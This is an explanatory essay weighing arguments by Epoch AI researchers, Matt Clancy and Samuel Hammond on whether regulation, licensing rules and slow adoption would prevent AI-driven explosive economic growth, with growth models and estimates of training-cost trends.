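# Epoch AI researchers on whether regulation and institutions would prevent explosive growth from AI

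## The question and the growth argument behind it

Explosive growth means the world economy growing about ten times faster than usual. Gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual output, has grown by about 3% a year in modern times, and AI able to replace human workers might, hypothetically, raise that to 30%. Some economists and AI researchers take the idea seriously because standard models of economic growth imply it once machines can do what workers do. A common objection is that institutions could prevent it: governments may restrict AI, licensing laws may keep it out of whole industries, and organisations may take decades to reorganise around it.

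Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on the question at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu co-founded the group in 2022, according to Fortune. Matt Clancy is an economist who writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a running review of academic research on innovation. In 2023 he was also a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper.

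Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, which Asterisk magazine published in June 2023. They wrote it over a few months that spring, with Clancy as the sceptic, as Clancy recounts in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*. Clancy expected many small obstacles, including slow-changing rules, to keep growth well below explosive rates. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and concluded that regulation might delay it but would probably not prevent it. They released the paper in September 2023 and revised it in October 2023 and July 2024. In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a computer model of how investment in AI affects automation and growth, with Erdil and Besiroglu among its authors.

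A month after GATE, Erdil and Besiroglu launched a company, Mechanize, with Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher. Its stated mission is to automate every job, as Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), and it began with software. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying a Business Insider story, cites a LinkedIn profile that lists Besiroglu at Google DeepMind from August 2026. The 2023 debate and paper predate all this, and their algebra can be judged on its own. But anything the two have said since spring 2025 about how easily AI will get past obstacles comes from people with a commercial stake in the answer.

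### Why AI workers could speed up growth

A firm that earns more can buy more machines and buildings, but a country's workforce grows only as fast as births and migration allow. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output increases its stock, which is true of machines but not of human workers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy. AI that does a worker's job would change this, because reinvested output can buy more of the chips it runs on.

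More workers also produce more ideas. In the debate, Besiroglu uses the economist Paul Romer's insight that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, whereas a building gets more crowded with each new tenant. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can double its output by running a second copy of everything it did before. The extra researchers also find better methods that raise productivity in both copies, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

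Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument into a small model. Since AI workers are themselves a kind of capital, one physical input is enough:

Y = AK^β

Y is output. K is the stock of capital, which now includes the computers that do people's jobs. A is total factor productivity, the amount of output the economy gets from a given stock of inputs, and it rises with new ideas. The exponent β measures how output responds to more capital while technology stays the same. At β = 1, doubling capital doubles output. A lower β means something else, such as land, is running short.

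Ideas accumulate by a rule of their own:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Here I is investment in research, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The long-run effect of research spending on productivity growth depends on the ratio λ/φ. If research spending grows steadily at 10% a year, productivity growth settles at λ/φ times 10% a year.

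Now suppose that the economy puts fixed shares of its output into research and into capital, and that output grows at some steady rate g. Capital then grows at g and contributes βg to the growth of output. Productivity contributes (λ/φ)g. Together they make output grow at (λ/φ + β)g, and if the sum in the bracket is above 1, that is faster than the g we started from. No steady rate can hold, and growth keeps accelerating. The condition for this is therefore:

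λ/φ + β > 1

In theory, such an economy reaches infinite output at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu don't take this literally, since resource limits must eventually constrain growth. They care about whether growth passes 30% before then.

For λ/φ they use about 0.32, a US estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Any β above 0.68 is then enough for explosive growth. With β = 1, doubling output and everything invested from it would eventually raise productivity by about a quarter and multiply output by about two and a half. In the same model, growth is not explosive today because people still do the work, so the only part of production that can be accumulated is ordinary capital. The paper assumes an exponent of about 0.3 for capital, and 0.3 plus 0.32 is well below 1. Long-run growth is then limited by population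 growth.

The underlying theory, semi-endogenous growth theory, fits the broad outline of economic history fairly well. Growth sped up over the millennia in which better technology fed more people, and it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. Electricity and computers brought no acceleration, which Besiroglu explains by saying that neither was a full substitute for a worker. However, the data for distant centuries are poor, and rival accounts treat institutions as the deeper cause of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give those accounts some weight and call their own evidence moderately strong. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that institutions matter for growth and that the semi-endogenous explanation leaves them out.

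That omission matters to the dispute because the gap between 0.68 and 1 is the model's only allowance for inputs that investment cannot increase. Erdil and Besiroglu test that allowance against land, energy and capital that takes a long time to build, but not against courts, planning boards or drug regulators. Yet an office that approves the same number of applications however much the economy spends would affect the formula much as scarce land does.

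### Growth without new ideas

The second route to explosive growth drops the research feedback altogether and holds technology constant. Output comes from workers, human or digital, and from other capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on more digital workers and more equipment, in the proportion that maximises growth. If one digital worker costs c dollars, the long-run growth rate works out at roughly 1,262 × s / c^0.7. Setting that to 30% gives the most a digital worker can cost:

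c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate the actual cost, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. They use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer). At the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, that much computing power comes to about $15,000 per worker. At that price a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is ordinary by Western historical standards and low by East Asian ones.

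The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain estimate is ten times higher, at the high end of Carlsmith's range, a worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. If equipment and chips lose 30% of their value a year, the required savings rate doubles to 40%. The $15,000 figure also looks too low. The formula needs the cost of adding a worker to the stock, but the paper spreads $60,000, for a chip and its electricity, over all the computation the chip performs in three years, which gives the cost of a year's work. By the same figures, one chip does the work of 1.6 people, so each digital worker costs about $37,500 and the savings rate has to be about 38%, before any allowance for wear.

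Cheaper hardware would make up much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would bring $37,500 down to $15,000 in a little over three years. But they leave out the cost of robot bodies and the likelihood that a rush for chips would raise their price. They say they do not strongly endorse the result. It is best read as showing that explosive growth doesn't depend entirely on AI making discoveries.

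Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether people could use all the extra output. When population doubles, output can double while each person stays as rich as before. But if what digital workers consume isn't counted in GWP, the output they add must go to existing people as more goods and services per head. Without better technology, there may be limits to how much more of the same people can use. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not speed up research. They respond that there is still a lot of room for growth, because bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over with no new inventions.

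### What counts as explosive, and how likely it is

The debate and the paper define explosive growth differently. In the paper, growth is explosive if GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest previous annual level. One such year is enough, and the comparison with the previous peak rules out recovery from a disaster. In the debate, Besiroglu defines it as at least ten times the annual growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy takes this to mean 20% a year per person, since output per person grew at about 2% a year over the twentieth century. Ten years at 20% would bring about ninety years of ordinary progress, which Clancy compares to going from covered wagons to rocket ships.

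A decade of 25% growth would count as explosive under the debate's definition, as Clancy reads it, but not under the paper's. A single year of 35% growth followed by a slump would count only under the paper's. The difference matters for the regulation objection, the argument that rules on training or using AI will keep growth from becoming explosive even if the technology could produce it. To prevent explosive growth in the paper's sense, rules must keep growth below the threshold every year, including the year after any repeal. To prevent it in the debate's sense, they only have to interrupt the run of high-growth years.

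Every probability in the dispute is also conditional on AI that can do most or all human tasks already existing. Besiroglu separately puts the chance of getting such AI this century at about 80%. Given such AI, Besiroglu's figure for explosive growth in the debate is 65% and Clancy's is 10% to 20%. Clancy's doubts are therefore about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and progress in AI does not by itself refute them. The paper is less consistent about this condition. Its introduction gives about even odds to "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth", as if the estimate included the chance that the technology arrives, while its closing discussion supports only the conditional claim.

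Erdil and Besiroglu express their verdicts in words with fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | 90% to 99% |
| Likely | 66% to 90% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 10% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

Epoch AI researchers judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", given AI that can do people's work. They consider it "unlikely" that regulation will block this growth. On the scale they use, "unlikely" allows a chance of up to one in three, so it is less dismissive than it sounds in everyday English.

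### Three kinds of obstacle

People who say that "institutions" will slow AI down may mean any of three things, which an AI system that could diagnose patients as well as a doctor can illustrate. First, a government might impose a new rule on AI itself, such as a cap on the computation developers may use for training, so that nobody builds the system. Second, the system might exist, but a medical licensing law written long before it might reserve diagnosis for physicians. Third, the law might allow the system, but hospitals might still take fifteen years to reorganise their records, staffing and habits around it. Economists call this third kind of delay a diffusion lag, which is the time between a technology becoming able to do a task and its wide use for that task.

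New rules on AI take political effort to create, and they have to hold across many countries to keep developers from moving elsewhere. In discussing regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu focus mostly on rules of this type, such as limits on large training runs or on the use of copyrighted data, but they also mention laws that would bar unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals.

Existing rules in other industries, such as licences, planning permission and drug trials, stay in force until somebody changes them, so the effort falls on those who want change. Clancy's examples of regulation are of this type, though they are only part of a longer list of obstacles, most of which have nothing to do with rules. Clancy gives future regulation of AI itself a single sentence, calling it "a whole can of worms".

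Adoption can be slow without any rule causing it, so repealing rules would not fix it. Besiroglu replied in the debate that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and forced expensive changes on everything around it, while AI that can do everything a person can would fit into existing processes with fewer changes. The paper's separate section on slow automation discusses a technical cause, which is that some tasks may need vastly more computation or data than others. Neither that cause nor regulation explains why a hospital might be slow to change its routines.

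## Erdil and Besiroglu: regulation would delay explosive growth but probably not prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu begin by conceding that regulation is a more plausible obstacle to explosive growth than it seemed a decade earlier. Deep learning has dominated AI for more than a decade, and its performance depends mainly on how many examples a system trains on and how many adjustable parameters it has. Both take computation, so a company that wants to train a leading system needs buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and therefore easier to regulate. Visible failures of AI could also frighten people into regulating it.

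Erdil and Besiroglu name three ways a government could slow AI's economic effects. It could restrict large training runs or make them more expensive. They think this would be enforceable for some time on runs above about 10^27 FLOP. It could also forbid AI to do certain work without human supervision. Or it could interpret intellectual property law so broadly that developers lose access to the data they need, which would also discourage investment by making AI less profitable.

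Training runs are getting close to 10^27 FLOP. The largest had probably passed 10^26 by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training computation for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that pace, going from 10^26 to 10^27 takes about seventeen months.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says regulation would be most likely to prevent explosive growth by limiting large training runs. If nobody builds the technology, nobody sees what it could do for growth, so pressure to allow it never develops. But he doubts this will happen. He expects regulation to delay explosive growth by "multiple years" at most, partly because he thinks convincing demonstrations are already close.

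### Value and rivalry

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, partly because AI that can do most human work might multiply output many times over, which no other recent invention could do. Governments would want that growth, and companies would have strong reasons to get around any rule that limited it. Better AI may also bring military advantage, which makes agreements between rival governments hard to keep. To prevent explosive growth, restrictions would have to hold across most of the world, possibly for several decades.

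A few holdout countries could be enough to defeat restrictions on AI. Suppose countries that produce 5% of world output allow AI everywhere and grow at 40% a year, while the rest of the world bans it and grows at 3%. At first the world economy grows at just under 5%. After thirteen years the permissive countries produce about three-quarters of world output, and world growth passes 30%. This assumes the permissive countries can find the land, energy and customers for an eightyfold expansion, and that nobody stops them by embargo or force.

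Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They think nuclear energy is a poor comparison because much less was at stake when governments restricted it. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that about 5% of the world's spending on inputs to production goes to energy, while 65% to 70% goes to labour. Cheaper energy also doesn't lead people to use much more of it.

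The weapons comparison is better evidence about building AI than about using it. A government can keep warheads in a few guarded bases, but explosive growth requires using AI in factories, offices and hospitals. Military rivalry gives a government little reason to change who may prescribe drugs, except that a bigger economy also makes a country stronger. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison for everyday use of AI. The United States nearly stopped building reactors for decades while keeping its warheads.

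The other historical case is England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machinery. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that six government departments worked on enforcement, but the list of banned exports left out the tools for making the machines. Workers left anyway, and smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and Parliament repealed them.

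However, the bans were meant to stop the machines from spreading abroad, and England kept adopting them at home. Besiroglu acknowledges that such controls aim to secure growth for the country that imposes them. The bans' failure suggests that one country cannot keep a valuable technology from others, which supports the point about holdouts, but it is not evidence that a country would fail to slow adoption within its own borders. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that the historical record is sparse, since few technologies have been able to raise output tenfold.

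### The falling cost of training

Even if a government wanted to keep its restrictions, they might become harder to enforce each year because better software reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. For computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu cite their own 2022 estimate that the requirement halves every 9 months, and a 2020 estimate of 16 months by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown.

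Take a system that needs 10^27 FLOP to train. Ten years contain seven and a half halvings at the slower rate and just over thirteen at the faster one. With the paper's figures for the speed and cost of an H100 chip, the requirements change as follows:

| | Today | In ten years, halving every 16 months | In ten years, halving every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 10^27 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
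| H100 chips needed to finish in a year | 20,000 | 110 | 2 |
| Cost at constant chip prices | $400 million | $2.2 million | $40,000 |

Chips get cheaper too. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it falls sixteenfold in a decade, and the last two costs fall to about $140,000 and $2,500. Inspectors can find 20,000 chips in one place, but finding every pair of chips in the world would take surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

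Erdil and Besiroglu use the human brain to show how far the computation needed to train an AI could fall. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, a thousandth of the training run in the example. Ten halvings would close that gap, which would take seven and a half years at the faster rate and a little over thirteen at the slower. They expect the first AI that can replace workers to need far more computation than a brain, but see no reason for the requirement to stop falling before it reaches the brain's level. The comparison is loose because evolution had shaped the brain before those thirty years began.

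More recent estimates mostly show a faster trend, but they are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the nine-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, and cites a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that required computation falls sixfold each year, but its other methods give results ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The run in the example would shrink from 10^27 to 10^23 FLOP in four years at tenfold a year, or in thirteen years at twofold.

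A limit on large runs might itself slow this decline. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains may come from methods that save more the larger the training run. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI cites experiments from the paper where the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Developers under a cap would miss the biggest savings. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data that other AI models produce. A cap would leave developers with fewer strong models to produce such data.

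It is unclear how much this helps regulators. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about modern systems extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI stops improving once training computation stops growing. It also raises the possibility that researchers favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A cap would give them a reason to look for efficiency gains at small scale.

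Governments could also restrict the research that brings costs down. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) proposes combining a cap on training with monitored data centres, tracking of new chips, international inspections and limits on research. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. He thinks governments could restrain AI for only a few months without some limits on research. He largely agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu about how enforcement would fail, but concludes that governments should act early, while training still needs large clusters and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

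Even then, inspectors' work would grow, because they would have to cover ever smaller clusters as training costs fell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold, which together cut the cost of training a given system by a factor of about four each year.

### The cost of using a model

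Developers pay to train a model once, but running it costs money every time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of using a model to reach a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

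These figures don't measure how fast a cap on training would erode. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which raises the cost of training. Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins.

The low cost of using AI matters more for bans on its use in particular jobs, because people who obey those bans give up larger savings. Low cost can also make private use hard to detect. The best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

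### Rules that cheap training does not weaken

If the law allowed only physicians to prescribe drugs, someone who trained an excellent diagnostic system at home for $2,500 still couldn't issue a valid prescription. Pharmacists would refuse to fill the system's prescriptions, and insurers wouldn't pay for them. Regulators could enforce the rule without monitoring computers, because the people and companies it binds work in the open. The same is true of rules on who may represent a client in court or approve a building.

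The argument from falling training costs therefore applies mainly to limits on developing AI. Erdil and Besiroglu have to rely on a different claim for rules on using AI, which is that its value will lead governments to repeal the rules or people to evade them. A doctor could evade a rule by letting software make every decision and only signing the forms, for example, but output could then grow only as fast as doctors could sign. Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that growth could be explosive even if people kept a sizeable share of tasks. Whether that is true depends on how large the share is and how badly the rest of the economy needs those tasks.

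Governments can also act quickly against the companies that supply the leading models. A US export-control order took two Anthropic models off the market from June 12 until July 1, 2026, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The falling cost of training did not hinder the order, because the models already existed. The order is a clear example of a state overriding a commercial interest in frontier AI, but it affected one company for nineteen days. Preventing explosive growth would mean restraining many companies in many countries for decades.

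### Does greater value make restriction harder?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect that the more valuable a technology is, the harder governments will find it to hold back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason why greater value could call for more caution. The two MIT economists model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. With the notation simplified, adoption in an industry is worthwhile only if

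N − O > p × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − N)/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and the old technology. D is the yearly damage the new technology would do after a disaster, and p is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the industry stuck with it. Society discounts the future at rate r, and the new and old technologies improve at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is the immediate gain from adopting the new technology. The right side is the expected loss, which is the old output the industry can no longer return to plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

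Faster improvement makes that damage grow faster too. If r is 5%, raising g_N from 3% to 4% halves r − g_N and so doubles the last term. Faster improvement also makes N pull ahead of O sooner, which favours adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after a certain date the danger outweighs this benefit, so a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly.

The result depends on damage rising in proportion to productivity and exceeding the technology's output after a disaster. The model also requires g_N to be below r, so it cannot represent a technology that grows at 30% a year unless society discounts the future by more than 30% a year. Most importantly, the model describes what would be best, and governments may do something else. Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms can adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, which fits Erdil and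 Besiroglu's prediction quite well. Still, a more powerful technology gives voters and officials more to fear as well as more to gain, so its value alone doesn't determine whether they will favor restricting it.

Erdil and Besiroglu list a version of this problem among their open questions. They ask whether the delays that regulation causes follow a power law in the value of the technology, meaning that each tenfold rise in value changes the delay by the same proportion. For example, if each tenfold rise halved the delay, and an ordinary invention were delayed forty years, one a thousand times as valuable would be delayed five. They also ask whether governments have often spent many decades blocking innovations worth a tenfold rise in output. They have no estimate for either question, although their case against the regulation objection depends heavily on the answers.

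### The verdict and later statements

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. To meet their standard for blocking it, rules would have to keep growth near historical rates for several decades, so a delay of five or ten years would not be enough. They call this unlikely because they found no compelling reason to be confident that restrictions would last that long. Their argument relies on a lack of evidence, and there is also little evidence that restrictions would collapse.

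Taking all nine objections into account, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth "about as likely as not". They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Clancy's range is almost entirely below 20%, though the debate used a different definition of explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's overall figure is higher than their ratings of individual objections might suggest. They rate five objections "unlikely" to succeed and four "very unlikely". If each of the five had a 20% chance and each of the four a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be 0.8^5 × 0.95^4, or about 27%. But they expect the objections to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that all of them fail. For example, if AI turned out less useful than their models imply, restricting it would cost less and regulators would meet less resistance, so regulation is most likely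 to hold where growth would have been disappointing anyway.

Erdil and Besiroglu also think institutions matter more for where explosive growth happens than for whether it happens. They regard culture and institutions as "corrections" to their model, and say institutions helped determine which countries industrialised first and will help determine which see explosive growth first. They first gave weight to rival accounts of economic history in the July 2024 revision, where they also grant that a larger workforce might not be enough for explosive growth. If those accounts are right, a country with bad institutions could run millions of AI workers and gain little from them, and the regulation objection would be considerably stronger than they conclude.

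Since founding Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu have become more categorical. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that barriers to full automation "will only delay the inevitable". They repeat the nuclear and English examples and add the US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects the essay's determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

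The essay contains little new evidence that would justify moving from "unlikely" to "inevitable", and it ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for a transformative technology, and that only giving it up entirely seems beyond human control. This concession matters a good deal for growth, because a country could develop AI that can do every job and still keep it out of many of them.

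## Matt Clancy: many small obstacles and slow-changing rules

In the Asterisk debate with Besiroglu, Clancy accepts that AI able to do most human work would speed up growth. But he thinks many separate obstacles would slow its use, even without a government ban, and would probably keep growth per person below 20% a year. He gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, mostly at rates just above that threshold. Besiroglu starts the debate at 65% but ends it by recommending a figure somewhere between 25% and 75%, a range that begins only five points above the top of Clancy's.

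### A century of automation at 2% a year

Machines now unload ships, work on assembly lines and do calculations that people once did by hand. Firms could in principle build as many of these machines as they wanted, and the workers whom the machines replaced moved to other jobs. Yet US output per person has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century.

Clancy explains this with a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing new technology takes an enormous number of tasks, all of them necessary. Innovation also gets harder over time, so each task needs 1% more hours of work every year to keep growth at 2%. Engineers automate 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has about 1% more workers, just enough to offset the rising difficulty, so growth stays at 2%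 even though machines do more of the work every year.

In this model, automating half the tasks at once would put twice as many people on each remaining task and double the pace of progress. A sudden jump to 90% would raise growth tenfold, to 20% a year, which is Clancy's threshold for explosive growth. But faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. If difficulty rises 1% for every 2% of progress, growth would fall from 20% to 10% within ten years and average about 15%. Clancy doesn't work through this case, but it fits his conclusion that explosive growth needs either much faster automation or the automation of everything.

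Besiroglu replies that a large enough supply of digital workers can partly make up for tasks that AI can't do. With 75% of tasks automated, he reckons the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling the human workforce, and he expects their number to grow at least that much. He thinks Clancy would have to show that at least 25% of tasks are beyond AI's abilities and that automation will take about a century. Otherwise, output could still rise ten- to a hundredfold within decades.

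However, "within decades" could mean a wide range of growth rates. Over twenty years, a hundredfold rise averages 26% a year, but a tenfold rise averages only 12%, well short of explosive growth.

Besiroglu also argues that bottlenecks might eventually make growth more explosive. While a few tasks hold back growth, productivity builds up in the rest of the economy, and automating those tasks releases the gains all at once. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about automation at a constant pace, which would bring slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. The argument holds if the last tasks are technically hard and somebody eventually automates them, but not if a law reserves them for people and nobody repeals it.

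Besiroglu argues that AI should break the historical pattern partly because it would need fewer changes to the processes around it than earlier machines did. He adds that engineers had to invent each earlier machine, whereas computation can replace some of their ingenuity, and money can buy more computation. He says the computation used to train AI systems doubled every six months for a decade and grew roughly 100-million-fold. (Doubling every six months for ten years gives only about a millionfold increase.) Clancy points out that the increase had not sped up economic growth.

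### Rules that change slowly

Many of Clancy's obstacles are rules that already exist. In the United States, companies have to run clinical trials to get Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to sell a new drug. Builders typically need planning permission and an environmental assessment, and operators of autonomous aircraft need clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers, architects, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy expects legislatures to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking".

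Besiroglu accepts that the law will probably keep AI out of some services, including medicine and legal practice. He also accepts that regulation has arguably held back nuclear energy, human genetic modification and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. But he expects pressure to remove or get around the rules on AI, because AI would be far more valuable than those technologies. He and Erdil make the same argument in their paper.

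He also suggests that AI could change who makes the rules. If it does most work more cheaply than people, human labour may lose most of its value. Governments could use AI to suppress protests, and companies could put data centres far from cities, where saboteurs would struggle to reach them. The people who profit from AI might then have a large say in how the state regulates it. Besiroglu calls this "very unfortunate". On regulation overall, he concludes only that there are many unknowns and that it is hard to be confident either way.

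Clancy objects that these political arguments assume AI is already very powerful. Governments would face intense pressure to lift restrictions only if AI could deliver extraordinary gains, and its owners would dominate politics only if it had already made workers dispensable. If a shortage of training data kept AI's effects modest, neither condition would hold and the rules would stay in place.

This is a strong objection to Besiroglu's argument about the owners of AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea that ordinary lobbying could change the rules, because industries lobby to change licensing rules, and sometimes succeed, for gains far smaller than a tenfold rise in output.

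Samuel Hammond thinks explosive growth would require much more than new licensing laws. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a response to Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, he finds it hard to imagine present institutions surviving even a fraction of the growth that paper describes. If growth did overcome regulatory bottlenecks, he argues, it would involve "massive property rights violations" and a wider change of institutional regime.

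Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that an economy can grow very quickly. It sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Hammond replies that China was growing from a much lower base. He says a person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly.

Hammond also considers technology and institutions more important for long-run living standards than the amount of labour or capital. He notes that when people move from poor countries to the United States, they immediately close at least 40% of the gap between their wages and Americans' wages. Their skills are the same as the day before, so the gain must come from where they now work. If so, AI workers would also be only as productive as the institutions around them allowed.

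Hammond doesn't estimate how fast institutions can adapt, and the car analogy doesn't imply a maximum rate. He expects AI to raise growth, perhaps dramatically for a while, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. Like Besiroglu, he connects explosive growth with political upheaval. A forecaster who considers that upheaval unlikely should consider explosive growth less likely too.

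### Waiting for results

Some delays would remain even if legislatures repealed every rule on Clancy's list. Crops need time to grow, and medical researchers have to wait for diseases to progress. A robot learning a trade might need as long as a human apprentice, because it would get examples only as fast as people do the work.

Besiroglu thinks much of this waiting could be avoided. If, say, a thousand times as much thought went into research, engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of testing one, redesigning it and launching the next a year later. Researchers could also plan more informative experiments and replace some physical experiments with simulations. In drug development, AI could combine the results of all earlier trials and predict which compounds are toxic.

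Parallel testing reduces the number of rounds. If a company would otherwise run five four-year trials in sequence, testing every variant at once might cut twenty years to four. But it can't shorten a single round, because no number of simultaneous trials can reveal a drug's four-year effects after one year. A simulation might, if the FDA accepted it in place of a trial, which would again depend on how quickly the rules change. Clancy calls many of these replies "pretty speculative", and he is right that the debate offers little evidence for them, though his own forecast of how long the delays will last is also speculative.

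Besiroglu proposes that a scarce raw material could seriously limit growth only if the economy can't do without it, even advanced technology can't replace it, and great effort can't raise its supply about tenfold. He knows of no good evidence that rare earth metals, Clancy's example, meet all three conditions. This is a fair test of the view that a single resource will stop explosive growth, but Clancy doesn't hold that view.

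### Do small obstacles add up?

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of which could prevent explosive growth on its own. Materials might hold back one industry, data another and licensing a third. Some people will keep paying for live concerts or classroom teaching because a person provides them. In advertising, politics and patent disputes, rivals might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

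Other industries would face no serious obstacle and might improve explosively. But their products would become cheap, and unless people bought vastly more of them, they would stop counting for much in GDP. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 1% of all spending. If its price falls by 99% and customers buy ten times as much, its share drops to about 0.1%. Growth then depends increasingly on the industries that are still improving slowly.

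Erdil and Besiroglu's ratings allow a rough test of how obstacles combine. The five objections they consider "unlikely" to succeed are regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and growth that official statistics fail to capture. The four "very unlikely" ones are unexpectedly hard research, people's preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits. If the nine were independent, the full range of the ratings would give these results:

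| Chance that each objection succeeds | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|
| Low ends: 10% for the five, 1% for the four | 57% |
| Midpoints: 21.5% and 5.5% | 24% |
| High ends: 33% and 10% | 9% |

Erdil and Besiroglu don't give these results, which are calculated from the ratings. The middle figure is already close to the top of Clancy's range, even though each objection looks weak by itself.

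Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to succeed or fail together, mainly because many depend on how much large numbers of intelligent systems can achieve by working in parallel. If these systems can achieve a great deal, they will find ways around most bottlenecks. Several objections also depend on how badly the economy needs the tasks that AI can't do.

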